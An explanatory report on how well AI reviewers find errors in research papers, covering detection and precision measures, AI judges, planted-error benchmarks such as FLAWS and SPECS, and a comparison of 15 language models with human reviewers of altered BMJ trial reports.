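# AI reviewers and errors in research papers: the evidence

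## AI reviewers and how error-finding is measured

In peer review, independent experts examine a piece of research before a journal or conference publishes it. An editor sends the manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, who read it, write down what they think is wrong or missing, and usually recommend accepting or rejecting it. Most are unpaid, and many are graduate students, postdoctoral researchers or junior professors, as Verma notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026). *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) lists three purposes of peer review: catching errors before they enter the literature, raising concerns about method that improve the published work, and helping scientists judge which findings to rely on. However, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers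 overlooked major errors and recommended accepting flawed papers.

An AI reviewer is a language model, alone or inside a larger program, that reads a manuscript and writes criticisms of it. Conferences and journals have begun trying AI reviewers as submissions outgrow the supply of human reviewers. Dozens of studies have measured how well these systems find errors.

How well AI reviewers find errors matters for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems already write, criticize and revise papers in a loop. If AI systems both write and check alignment research, people need to know which errors the checking catches.

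### From a single prompt to a review pipeline

The simplest AI reviewer is a single request to one model, containing the whole manuscript and an instruction called a prompt. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested three models with each of two prompts, a single sentence asking for a referee report and 978 lines of detailed instructions. Verma took the text of the prompts from a conference's reviewer guidelines and asked for scores on nine criteria. Xi and colleagues asked for up to ten passages that contain errors, with the most important first, instead of a general review.

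A model can take only so much text into account at once, including its own intermediate reasoning, so checking a long proof line by line can exhaust the limit of a single request. One remedy is to run the model many times and combine the findings, but Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that this gives the reader many more possible problems to check. Suppose each run lists ten possible problems, with a 10% chance that a critical error is among them. Ten runs then leave a person with about 100 candidates to sift for one expected find, and if the runs are independent, there is still a 35% chance that the critical error is not among them.

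Developers therefore build review pipelines, programs that run one or more models through set steps. Google's Paper Assistant Tool first divides a paper into segments by theme and gives the harder segments more computing time. Separate model runs then examine each segment with access to the full paper. A last step merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses web search to catch references to papers or theorems that do not exist. OpenAIReview, an open-source program, goes through a paper passage by passage. It keeps a running summary of definitions, equations and claims so the model can notice a symbol that conflicts with its definition several sections earlier. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAIReview against other review programs.

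Many pipelines add tools. The system that Biswas and colleagues built for the AAAI-26 conference reviews a paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model can run Python code in the evaluation and correctness stages and search the web in the significance stage. It then drafts a review, criticizes the draft and revises it. Skepthical, the pipeline of Zubeldia and colleagues, makes checks compulsory. It downloads cited papers to see whether they support the claims attributed to them, tests equations with algebra software and recomputes numbers with code. Their study also included Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, which had similar tools but did not have to use them.

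However they are built, AI reviewers mostly produce lists of criticisms. Kim and colleagues define a review item as one criticism of one aspect of the paper, and most of the measures below count these items.

### Detection rate, precision and base rate

To score a reviewer, researchers need a ground truth, an independently established record of what is wrong with each paper. They can plant errors in papers, use mistakes that authors have admitted, or ask experts to check each criticism.

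The table describes an invented reviewer that reads 50 papers. Ten of them contain one known error each. The other 40 are sound.

| Count | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers read | 50 |
| Papers with a known error | 10 |
| Known errors | 10 |
| Known errors found | 7 |
| Criticisms made | 20 |
| Criticisms that are correct | 15 |
| Sound papers that drew a criticism | 4 |

The detection rate, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of known errors that the reviewer reports, here 7 of 10, or 70%. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The other five are false alarms. The base rate is the share of papers that contain a given kind of error before review, here 10 of 50, or 20%.

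Seven of the 15 correct criticisms match the known errors. The other eight identify real mistakes that nobody had listed, which is common because papers already contain errors before researchers plant more. Scoring this reviewer against the list alone would count those eight as false and give a precision of 35%. A study with planted errors therefore yields a detection rate but no precision. Litvak (2026) notes in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* that measuring precision on a benchmark of 100 planted errors would require experts to verify every flagged issue.

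Detection rates also depend on how many criticisms a reviewer may make. A reviewer that objected to every sentence would find nearly every error. Some researchers therefore cap the number of criticisms and report a hit rate at k, the share of papers in which the known error is among at most k reported problems. In the tests by Xi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 found 19.2% of the planted errors when only its top three passages counted and 39.1% when its top ten did. It is hard to compare two detection rates without knowing how many criticisms each allowed.

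### Two meanings of "false-positive rate"

Researchers use the term "false-positive rate" for two quantities. One is the share of a reviewer's flags that are false. In the table this is 5 of 20, or 25%, which is 100% minus the precision. The other is the share of sound papers that the reviewer flags, here 4 of 40, or 10%. An author deciding whether an AI review is worth reading needs the first figure, while an editor who wants to hold back every flagged paper for closer inspection needs the second, to know how many sound papers will be delayed.

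A reviewer can do well when false alarms are counted per criticism and badly when they are counted per paper. If it makes 20 criticisms of every paper and 95% of them are correct, it still produces one false alarm per paper on average. Counting flags and counting papers gave very different results in *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of published AI research. People checked 316 of the AI checker's flags and confirmed 263 as mistakes, so about 17% of those flags were false. Yet the checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the 2,500 papers. The 99.2% is not a false-positive rate by either measure, because nobody had established that the papers were sound, but flagging nearly every paper would be useless for sorting good papers from bad.

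Zubeldia and colleagues report the share of flags that are false, measured on "clean" copies of papers, in which the researchers planted no errors. These copies may still contain genuine errors, and a flag counts as false only if adjudication finds it clearly false. Ambiguous flags count toward the total but not as false, so the rate is lower than it would be under a stricter rule. Every flag on an error-free paper would be false, so a low rate on clean copies is partly a sign that the reviewer found real flaws in them.

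The share of flagged papers that really contain an error depends on the base rate, which is how common errors are among the papers reviewed. Suppose the invented reviewer flagged the seven papers whose known error it found but not the other three. It also flagged four sound papers, so 7 of its 11 flagged papers (64%) contain an error. If the same reviewer performs equally well on 500 papers, of which only 10 contain an error, it flags 7 of those 10 and 49 (10%) of the 490 sound papers. Only one in eight flagged papers then contains an error.

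### How an AI judge decides whether a review found an error

Testing a dozen reviewers on a benchmark with hundreds of errors requires thousands of decisions about whether a review mentions a particular error. Researchers usually have a language model, called an AI judge, make these decisions by comparing each review with a description of the error.

Many cases are easy to score. In one paper, Zubeldia and colleagues had software change the number of dwarf galaxies in the abstract from 14 to 140, while the body still listed 14. A review that points out the mismatch has found the error. A review that calls the sample "poorly described" is harder to score. It doesn't identify the mistake, but it concerns the right part of the paper and might lead an author to notice the extra zero, so a lenient judge may give it credit even though a strict one would not.

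Studies differ in what they count as finding an error. Nguyen and colleagues require a comment to quote roughly the passage they altered. An AI judge then rates from 1 to 5 how well the comment's explanation matches the planted error, and a score of 3 or more counts as finding it. Xi and colleagues accept either enough shared words between the reported passage and the faulty one or a match according to an AI judge. Jayaram and colleagues used a judge that accepts any logically equivalent description of an error, whereas the original scoring for the same test set required exact keywords. They warn that the two sets of scores are therefore not directly comparable.

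An AI reviewer's score can depend heavily on which model judges its reviews. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) had models look for the errors that had led authors to withdraw their papers. The same reviews by OpenAI's o3 model scored 80.4% when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, 50.2% when o3 was the judge, and 48.2% when both had to agree. Gemini sometimes guessed when information was missing. When a review criticized an unnumbered equation and the author's note mentioned equation 13, Gemini called it "extremely likely" that they were the same equation.

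Scores also fall when a reviewer must give the correct reason for each fault. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) concerns documents with outdated clauses, not research papers, but the problem is the same. One model caught 62% of the faults when any finding counted, but 33% when the finding had to give the correct reason. The other fell from 76% to 24%. The stricter rule was difficult to apply, and a human annotator agreed with the automatic scorer on only 35 of 50 replies.

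Researchers can check an AI judge against people. When Xi and colleagues did this, their two human annotators disagreed on 11% of cases. Where the annotators agreed, the automatic scoring recognized 98% of the finds that both humans accepted, and 91% of the finds it credited were right. AI judges are more reliable when they score detection, where they have an answer key, than when they score false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues used panels of three models from different companies. When the judges compared a review with a list of planted errors, their votes correlated at 0.90 or higher, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they had to decide without a key whether a general criticism of a clean copy was valid, the correlation fell to between 0.32 and 0.58.

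### The main study designs

Planting errors in papers lets researchers measure a reviewer's detection rate and compare reviewers on the same mistakes. It cannot show how well a reviewer would detect the errors scientists actually make, because, as Litvak points out, nobody knows how common each type is. For example, a reviewer that catches 90% of arithmetic slips and 10% of missing disclosures would score 50% if researchers planted equal numbers of both, but would catch only 18% of real errors if nine in ten were missing disclosures and the rest were arithmetic slips.

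Researchers can measure an AI reviewer's false alarms by running it on sound papers, or on copies of the test papers without the planted errors. The measurement is reliable only to the extent that they can be sure the papers are sound.

Researchers can measure how often an AI reviewer detects real errors by using papers whose mistakes were identified in an author's withdrawal note or a published correction. This covers only errors that somebody noticed. When the errors in a paper aren't known in advance, people can check what the reviewer flags. This gives its precision, the share of flagged errors that are real, but not its detection rate, because the total number of errors is unknown.

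Scientists can rate whether reviewers' criticisms are correct and whether they matter. Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 items from human and AI reviews. The scientists rated each item for correctness, then rated correct items for significance, and those that were at least marginally significant for evidence. Such ratings don't cover errors that no reviewer raised.

Comparisons with human reviews measure agreement on either the verdict or the individual criticisms. Agreement on the verdict is weaker evidence because two reviewers can recommend rejection for different reasons. Even when reviewers agree on a criticism, it can still be wrong.

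Conference trials show AI reviews to authors and human reviewers during real decisions. Surveys like the one Biswas and colleagues ran can show whether people found the reviews useful and whether the reviews changed anyone's assessment of a paper. But organizers cannot calculate what share of the errors the AI reviewer caught without knowing which errors the submitted papers contain.

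## The same planted errors given to human reviewers and AI models

In the 1990s, medical journals planted errors in papers to test their human reviewers. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 language models the papers from a later experiment of this kind. People and models had then looked for the same errors in the same papers, whereas most planted-error tests of AI reviewers have no human reviewers to compare with.

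### How many planted errors human reviewers find

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and added eight weaknesses to it. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 returned a report. The average report commented on two of the eight. A few reviewers noticed four or five, and many noticed none. The researchers tested whether reviewers did better when they didn't know who wrote the paper or when they had to sign their reports, and neither made a significant difference.

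Baxt and colleagues, in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), wrote a fictitious report, with 10 major and 13 minor errors, of a trial in which the drug propranolol appeared to relieve migraine. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent it to all 262 of its reviewers, and 203 replied. Those who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. On average, each reviewer found about 3.4 of the 10 major errors.

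Rust's team reused papers from a third experiment, which tested whether training helps reviewers. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published reports of randomized controlled trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance. The trials compared ways of organizing medical work, a subject that reviewers from any medical specialty could follow. The researchers removed the authors' names, changed the titles and put nine major and five minor errors into each paper. Reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, then read the papers one at a time, several months apart. After the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-study package and a control group got no training.

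The same team later analyzed the errors that the 607 reviewers caught and missed, in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008). On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper and gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first. Individual reviewers therefore differed widely, and someone one standard deviation above the average found four or five of the errors in that paper.

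| Experiment | Errors planted per paper | Reviews received | Mean number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 221 | 2 (25%) |
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major, 13 minor | 203 | about 3.4 of the major errors (34%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major, 5 minor | 418 to 522 | 2.58 of the major errors (29%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 major, 5 minor | 418 to 522 | 2.71 of the major errors (30%) |
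| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 major, 5 minor | 418 to 522 | 3.0 of the major errors (33%) |

Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors for a while. On the second paper, sent two to three months after the training, the self-study group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, against 2.13 for the control group. On the third paper, about six months later, the averages were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71. The differences on the third paper were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for each reviewer's performance on the first paper and for the number of comparisons. Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence, reviewed 10 studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may help reviewers detect errors slightly better.

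*BMJ* reviewers most often caught biased randomization, which means that patients weren't assigned to treatments by chance. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss major errors about a study's context. In Baxt and colleagues' experiment, 68% of reviewers failed to notice that the results didn't support the paper's conclusions.

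### Results for 15 language models

Rust's team, with members in the United States, Canada and Singapore, posted its study on medRxiv, a website where medical researchers share papers before journals review them. Gomenyuk's article in the Russian science magazine *N + 1* (2026) and *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?*, from the Polish technology site Geekweek Interia, describe the results.

On the *BMJ* papers, the human reviewers found 27% of the planted errors. The weakest of the 15 models found 53%, and the strongest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%. The team also assembled a second set of papers, from randomized trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in these. Gomenyuk also reports scores for two OpenAI models, 94% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 86% for GPT-6 Luna.

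The 27% is slightly lower than the 29% to 33% in the table, most likely because it covers all 14 errors in each paper, while the table covers only the nine major ones. If so, the average reviewer found close to four of the 14 errors, including about one of the five minor ones.

The three papers had 14 errors each, or 42 in total. Opus 5.5 missed about two of them, and the weakest model missed about 20. A gap of two percentage points between models is less than one error, so the test is too small to rank the best models. The gap between people and models is much larger, with even the weakest model finding nearly twice the share of errors that the average reviewer did. That model roughly matched a human reviewer one standard deviation above the average.

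Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written each one. In the *BMJ* trial, two researchers did the scoring, and their counts of major errors agreed closely (correlation 0.91). If the AI judges gave credit for vaguer descriptions than those researchers did, the reviewing models' scores are too high relative to those in the trial.

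In Zhang and Abernethy's test on withdrawn papers, stricter judging cut the score of the same reviews by about 40%. The same cut in Rust's study would lower Opus 5.5 from 96% to about 58%, still twice the human figure, and the weakest model from 53% to about 32%, close to the human figure. A drop that large is unlikely in Rust's study because its judges had descriptions of the planted errors, whereas Zhang and Abernethy's judges had only authors' withdrawal notes. The strongest models' lead over human reviewers is therefore fairly secure even if Rust's judging was lenient, though the weakest models' lead is less certain.

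### Whether the models had seen the errors before

A language model can score well on a test by remembering the answers if both were in its training text, much of which comes from the web. Researchers call this contamination, and the *BMJ* papers are an obvious candidate for it. Schroter and colleagues put the altered papers on the journal's website in 2004, with descriptions of the deliberate errors. A model trained on those pages could list the errors without working out what was wrong with the papers.

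A model could also recognize the original articles, which were in print before the experiment, and notice what had changed. Schroter and colleagues report that some human reviewers came across the originals while searching the literature. Some of them assumed that a published paper must be good, while others realized that somebody had tampered with it and looked harder.

Rust's team added the 2026 trials to reduce the risk that Opus 5.5 was mainly recalling the old answer key. If it had been, it should have done worse on these papers, which appeared two decades later. Its score rose from 96% to 99%, which is good evidence that it can find these kinds of error in a paper it has not seen.

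The newer papers don't remove every advantage a model could get from its training, because they contain the same 14 types of error, and the list of types has been online since 2004. A model that has learned the list can look for those errors in any paper that resembles the test. Researchers could check this by planting methodological errors not on the list and seeing whether the detection rate falls.

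Publication dates are also an imperfect guide to what was in a model's training data. Medical researchers usually register a trial's design publicly before they recruit patients, and many post a preprint before the journal article appears. Details of a trial published in 2026 may therefore have been online years earlier. A model trained on the registered design could spot an altered passage because it contradicts that design. This is a legitimate way to catch an error, but it wouldn't work on a paper whose plans were never public.

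Finally, the comparison between old and new papers assumes that the two sets are equally hard. If the errors in the newer papers were easier to see, an AI model could score higher on them even if not having seen the papers before lowered its score somewhat. Human scores on the newer papers would show whether those errors were easier, but both press reports take the human figure from the *BMJ* experiment. The 27% should therefore be compared with the 96%, which comes from the same papers, and not with the 99%, which comes from the newer ones.

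### Whether people and models had the same task

The human reviewers had three weeks for each paper. Those in the *BMJ* experiment spent a little under two hours on a paper on average, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review that pooled several trials. The models' averages ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes. But the human reviewers were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study, so some may have made less effort than they would for a real submission.

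An earlier experiment by Godlee and colleagues suggests that knowing about the study had no large effect on how many weaknesses reviewers commented on. One group believed it was reviewing an ordinary submission. The researchers combined this group with another that had the same instructions but knew about the study. Together they commented on 1.9 weaknesses on average, while the other groups, which all knew, averaged between 1.7 and 2.1.

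The reviewers' instructions are a more serious problem. The *BMJ* reviewers received the journal's standard guidance and had to recommend whether to publish the paper, which gave them little reason to list every fault. If patients were not randomly assigned to treatments, the trial's main result is unreliable, and one paragraph saying so is enough to justify rejection. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject a paper. They add that the *BMJ* would not usually send its reviewers papers this poor.

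Listing every methodological error is a different task from writing an ordinary referee report, and a model told to do it has no reason to stop after the first serious error. The press reports do not describe the instructions given to Rust's models. If the prompt asked for errors, part of the gap between people and models comes from the prompt. A clean test would give both the same instructions, either by asking people for a full list of errors or by asking models for an ordinary referee report and scoring only the errors it includes.

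Stopping early cannot explain all the errors that human reviewers missed. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no fatal flaw to stop at, yet they found fewer errors than those who recommended it. Fewer than 40% of them mentioned the biased randomization, the error reviewers caught most often. Baxt and colleagues also found that reviewers who wanted to accept the paper caught the fewest errors. These reviewers apparently had not seen the problems. Noticing a major error but thinking it too minor to mention would also be a failure.

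The comparison is also between one model and one person, while editors usually ask several people to review a paper. If three reviewers worked independently, each found 27% of the errors on average, and every error were equally easy to spot, together they would find 61%. The real figure would be lower, because some errors are much easier to spot than others and reviewers tend to find the same ones. Three reviewers together would probably do about as well as the weakest models in Rust's study and much worse than the best.

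The human reviews are also more than 20 years old, since the *BMJ* accepted the report of its experiment in November 2003. Reviewers today have had far longer to get used to formal standards for reporting trials and may do better, but a study that compares 2026 models with reviewers from the early 2000s can't measure any improvement.

### False alarms and the checklist for trial reports

The *BMJ* experiment counted how many of the planted errors each reviewer reported, but not how many of the reviewer's criticisms were wrong. Neither press report gives a false-alarm rate for the models. This omission matters more than usual because every paper contained the same 14 types of error, so a program that printed the same 14 complaints about any trial, without reading it, would have found every planted error.

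Real models are unlikely to be that crude, but a model could do something similar by raising every common objection to a clinical trial, whether or not it applies. This would increase its detection rate while making its reviews worse. Running the models on the original papers would show whether this was happening. A model that reports biased randomization in the altered paper but not in the original has correctly assessed the relevant passage.

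Geekweek Interia reports that the models also pointed out flaws in papers from respected journals, and that relying on human reviewers alone is therefore becoming dangerous and unethical. A detection rate is not enough to support that conclusion, because AI reviewers also raise false alarms. If there are many of them, authors and editors will spend time on unfounded objections or learn to ignore the AI's reports.

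Trial reports are also unusually well suited to systematic checking. Since 1996, medical researchers have had a standard list, called CONSORT, of what such a report must contain. It includes how the researchers generated the random sequence, how they kept it hidden from the people enrolling patients, who knew which treatment each patient was getting, and what outcomes the trial measured. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that the list was updated in 2001, 2010 and 2025. The list and many explanations of it are online, so language models have had ample opportunity to learn it.

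The CONSORT checklist covers whether a report describes a procedure, not whether the procedure was sound. Still, a reader who goes through the list item by item has to look at the sentence on randomization, including any error planted there, while a reader who writes down overall impressions may never stop at that sentence.

People also do much better with a list. In one comparison, early-career researchers used an online tool to check trial reports on nine points. Eight came from CONSORT, and the ninth was whether the main outcome had changed since the trial was planned. They identified 84% of the inadequately reported points, compared with 19% in the usual peer review. This gap between two groups of people is about as large as the one between the best models and the *BMJ* reviewers.

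A detection rate doesn't count false alarms. In the same comparison, the researchers with the tool caught more of the inadequate points but also objected to 37% of the adequate ones, compared with 20% in the usual reviews. The usual reviews objected to 19% of the inadequate points, about the same rate as for adequate ones, so their objections didn't indicate where the problems were.

By contrast, Cochrane found that merely emailing reviewers to ask them to check the items on reporting checklists probably makes little or no difference to how complete the published papers are. The tool may have worked because it required a separate answer on each point. A language model that works through a paper methodically does something similar, without getting bored. This thoroughness probably explains some of the advantage that Rust's team measured. It is useful to a journal, but it is a weaker ability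 than spotting an error that no list mentions.

*Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an analysis of 463 abstracts from five leading medical journals, which followed the CONSORT guidelines only 67% of the time. With omissions that common, a reviewer can be right fairly often just by complaining that information is missing. But Gomenyuk points out that an error in an article does not prove that the underlying study had a fundamental flaw. The researchers may have randomized their patients properly and described it badly. Gomenyuk would treat the models more like a spell-checker than a full alternative to reviewers.

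Schroter and colleagues cautioned in 2004 that their findings on how humans review randomized trials might not extend to other kinds of study. The same caution applies to the models' scores. There is no agreed list of 14 common errors for a theoretical argument or an experiment with a new method, so a reviewer has to work out from the paper itself what could be wrong.

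## Benchmarks that plant errors in papers by software

Testing AI reviewers on papers that don't report clinical trials requires errors fitted to each paper, and researchers at first wrote these by hand. For *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short, fictional computer science papers with one error each. OpenAI's GPT-4 found the error in seven of them, with occasional false alarms, while eight other models of the time found none.

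Writing errors by hand takes too long for a large test, so later researchers had language models write them. Their benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule, cover far more papers and kinds of error than the medical experiments did. But the errors a model writes may differ from the mistakes scientists make.

### How software plants an error

Nguyen and colleagues started with 74 recent preprints from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and pure mathematics. They used a five-step process to plant four kinds of error: slips in equations, false claims, faulty reasoning in proofs, and flaws in the design or analysis of experiments.

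1. Extract. A simple program, with no language model in it, scans the source file of the paper and lists passages that could hold an error. The type of passage limits the type of error. An equation can get a wrong sign, a proof can lose one of its cases, and a paragraph about an experiment can reverse cause and effect.
2. Generate. Google's Gemini 3 Flash picks passages from the list and rewrites them. It also explains how a careful reader could discover each error from the paper alone.
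3. Validate. A program throws out alterations that change nothing, overlap with another alteration or break the typesetting. Of 3,670 alterations, 3,577 passed.
4. Verify. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers four questions about each alteration. Is the new passage well formed? Is there something concrete to judge it against, usually elsewhere in the paper? Does the alteration contradict that? Is it merely cosmetic? An alteration stays only if the answers are yes, yes, yes and no.
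5. Insert. A program writes the surviving alterations into the source file.

In one of their illustrations, the altered theorem drops a condition. A continuous function on a compact set (roughly, one that is closed and of limited extent) is bounded. Without the word "compact", the theorem is false, because it also covers functions such as f(x) = x on the whole number line, which grows without limit.

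The 74 papers had 3,365 planted errors in total, with a median of 46 per paper. The researchers made a separate altered copy of each paper for each of three families of error, so each copy had about 15 errors on average.

An AI reviewer then reads the altered copies, and Gemini 3 Flash, which also wrote the errors, judges the reviewer's comments. The researchers varied widely how closely a comment had to quote the altered passage, and the number of errors counted as found changed by at most one in a sample of 58.

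### Detection rates in Nguyen and colleagues' test

The two most expensive models reviewed only 24 of the papers, so the main results come from those 24. Each model reviewed papers once from a single prompt and once inside OpenAIReview, the program that goes through a paper passage by passage.

| Model | Single prompt | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% |
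| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 33.0% |
| All six combined | – | 83.3% |

OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 had the highest detection rate, at 71.6%. Combining the findings of all six models raised the rate to 83.3%, because some models caught errors that others missed. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure false alarms in this test, and a combined review would include every model's false alarms.

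Some of OpenAIReview's advantage probably comes from making more comments. On a separate set of weaker conference papers, GPT-5.5 averaged 22 comments per paper in OpenAIReview and seven with the single prompt. The test also puts selective reviewers at a disadvantage. A commercial program called Reviewer3 found only 26.5% of the errors, but it usually gives just the five to ten most important comments. Even ten comments that each identified a different error would cover only two-thirds of the 15 errors in a copy.

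OpenAIReview also helped models find faulty reasoning, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The paper's introduction reports a rise from 36.8% to 68.4%, while its detailed results for GPT-5.5 show a rise from 60% to 70%. Both comparisons seem to rest on very few errors. For example, 36.8% and 68.4% would correspond to finding 7 and 13 of 19 errors. The four cheaper models reviewed all 74 papers, which gives a larger sample. Together they found 38% of the reasoning errors with a single prompt and 54% in OpenAIReview.

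All these rates probably understate what AI reviewers can do now. The researchers ran the models without their reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are also older than the best models in Rust's study of trial reports.

### Why a perfect reviewer might not score 100%

One of the researchers checked 40 of the planted errors by hand, ten of each kind, and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors at all. In some of the other seven, the software had replaced only part of a number, for instance turning 5 × 10⁻⁶ into 5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶. In others, the paper neither supported the altered claim nor showed it to be wrong.

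If the sample is typical, a reviewer that reported every valid error and nothing else would score 82.5%, or 95% if the ambiguous cases are also errors. OpenAIReview's 71.6% could therefore mean it found as many as 87% of the valid errors, assuming it got no credit for the others.

This 82.5% ceiling is approximate. With 40 errors checked, the true share of valid ones could plausibly be from 68% to 91%. A reviewer can also score above the ceiling, because it may get credit for pointing out a garbled number that wasn't counted as a valid error in the hand check. The six models' combined score of 83.3% is slightly above the ceiling.

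### Errors that invalidate a paper's claims

The test by Nguyen and colleagues counts a wrong subscript and a broken proof equally. Xi and colleagues designed their benchmark, FLAWS, to include only errors that would invalidate one of a paper's main claims. They took 623 papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning and gave each one to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models listed the paper's main claims and then wrote an error to undermine each one. A model could change several passages to keep an error consistent throughout the paper.

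The researchers then removed the easy errors. They first asked the model that had written each error whether it was too easy to find. If the error passed, they gave the altered paper to a fresh copy of the same model, told it that the paper contained an error, and discarded the error if the copy found it. These checks and some technical failures left 468 of GPT-5's 9,154 errors (5%) and 1,287 of Gemini's 4,025 (32%). The final benchmark has 713 altered papers, each with one error.

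Five models then searched the altered papers. Each could name up to ten passages, which had a length limit so that the models couldn't copy out whole pages. GPT-5 found the most errors, 39.1%, followed by DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 with 35.2%. Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found between 20% and 23%. These three typically named only four or five passages, while the top two named nine. When only the first passage each model named was counted, GPT-5 found 9.0% and Grok 4 found 8.8%, so much of GPT-5's lead over Grok 4 came from its additional guesses.

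Invalid errors explain little of these low scores, since human annotators judged 110 of 118 planted errors to be valid. Removing easy errors lowered the scores much more. In the last filtering step, GPT-5 found 726 (53%) of the 1,358 remaining errors that it had written, although it had already judged them not to be too easy. The 39.1% is therefore a detection rate for errors that one model had already failed to find, and the rate for all the claim-breaking errors that the models wrote would be much higher.

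In the final test, GPT-5 found 31% of the errors that it had written and then missed during filtering. Some of these finds are due to the final test's more lenient scoring, but others are probably due to variation in what the model finds from one attempt to the next.

### Errors in full reviews

Xi and colleagues told the models to look for errors, whereas Biswas and colleagues tested whether an ordinary review would mention them. They built a benchmark called SPECS to test the review pipeline for the AAAI-26 conference. GPT-5.4 altered 120 papers from the previous year's conference to produce 783 versions, each with one error. The errors concern the five aspects of a paper that the pipeline examines. For example, an evaluation error might be the removal of an important comparison, and a correctness error might be a change to an equation or a proof.

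A single prompt found 42.9% of the errors and the full pipeline found 63.9%. Both used GPT-5, so the gain comes from the pipeline's extra steps and tools. The share found rose from 61.1% to 76.4% for errors of correctness, and from 26.0% to 44.8% for errors of significance, which concern how the work compares with earlier research and why it matters. The pipeline's significance stage found 53.3% of the significance errors, but the final review omitted some of them.

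The rate on significance may also be low because some of the planted errors were trivial, and a reviewer with good judgment would lose points for leaving them out. Two people independently examined 35 of the planted errors. They agreed that 22 were valid errors that a reviewer should report and that nine were too minor to mention, and they disagreed about the other four. The 22 included six of the seven correctness errors but only three of the seven significance errors.

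A reviewer that mentioned only the errors both people considered worth reporting would score about 63%, almost exactly the pipeline's score. The check didn't compare the errors the pipeline found with the two people's verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the pipeline found the ones worth reporting. But the 36% of errors that the pipeline missed cannot all count as failures. The AI judge seems to have added little further uncertainty, since two other people agreed with 39 of the 40 decisions they checked.

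For *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) had several models plant 10 to 20 errors each in copies of 220 machine-learning papers. They tested AI reviewers on 46 of these papers. In a single pass, GPT-5 found 51.4% of the errors, the highest rate of any model. It found 62% when it read the papers section by section and had a summary of the whole paper.

### How planted errors may differ from real ones

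When scientists make a mistake, they often carry it through the whole paper. A wrong formula in the methods leads to wrong numbers in the results and a conclusion that agrees with them. Software that alters only one passage creates a contradiction with the rest of the paper, which a reviewer can spot without knowing which passage is right. Nguyen and colleagues' verification step favors such errors, because it usually keeps an alteration only if it conflicts with something else in the paper.

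Xi and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the model change several passages. But they also require that a reader can detect the error from the text alone. This is necessary for a fair test, but it excludes many of the most damaging mistakes in real research, such as a bug in the analysis code or a mislabeled column in the data. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore evidence that an AI reviewer can check a paper's internal consistency and reasoning, but little evidence that it would notice incorrect results when the text is consistent.

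Planted errors may also be more local than real ones. Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write the errors, and gave it each passage with only about 200 characters of text on either side, plus the other passages on the list. Nearly a third of the errors were slips within a single equation. A poor choice of research question or an experiment that could not test the hypothesis affects the whole paper, and software cannot easily plant such a flaw by rewriting a paragraph.

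Some planted errors read awkwardly, which makes them easier to find. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used models to plant 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 papers from AI conferences, and had people rate how naturally 50 of them read. The raters found that 34% of the passages did not flow coherently from one sentence to the next, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. Teo and colleagues point out that contradictions written by people might also disrupt the flow of a passage.

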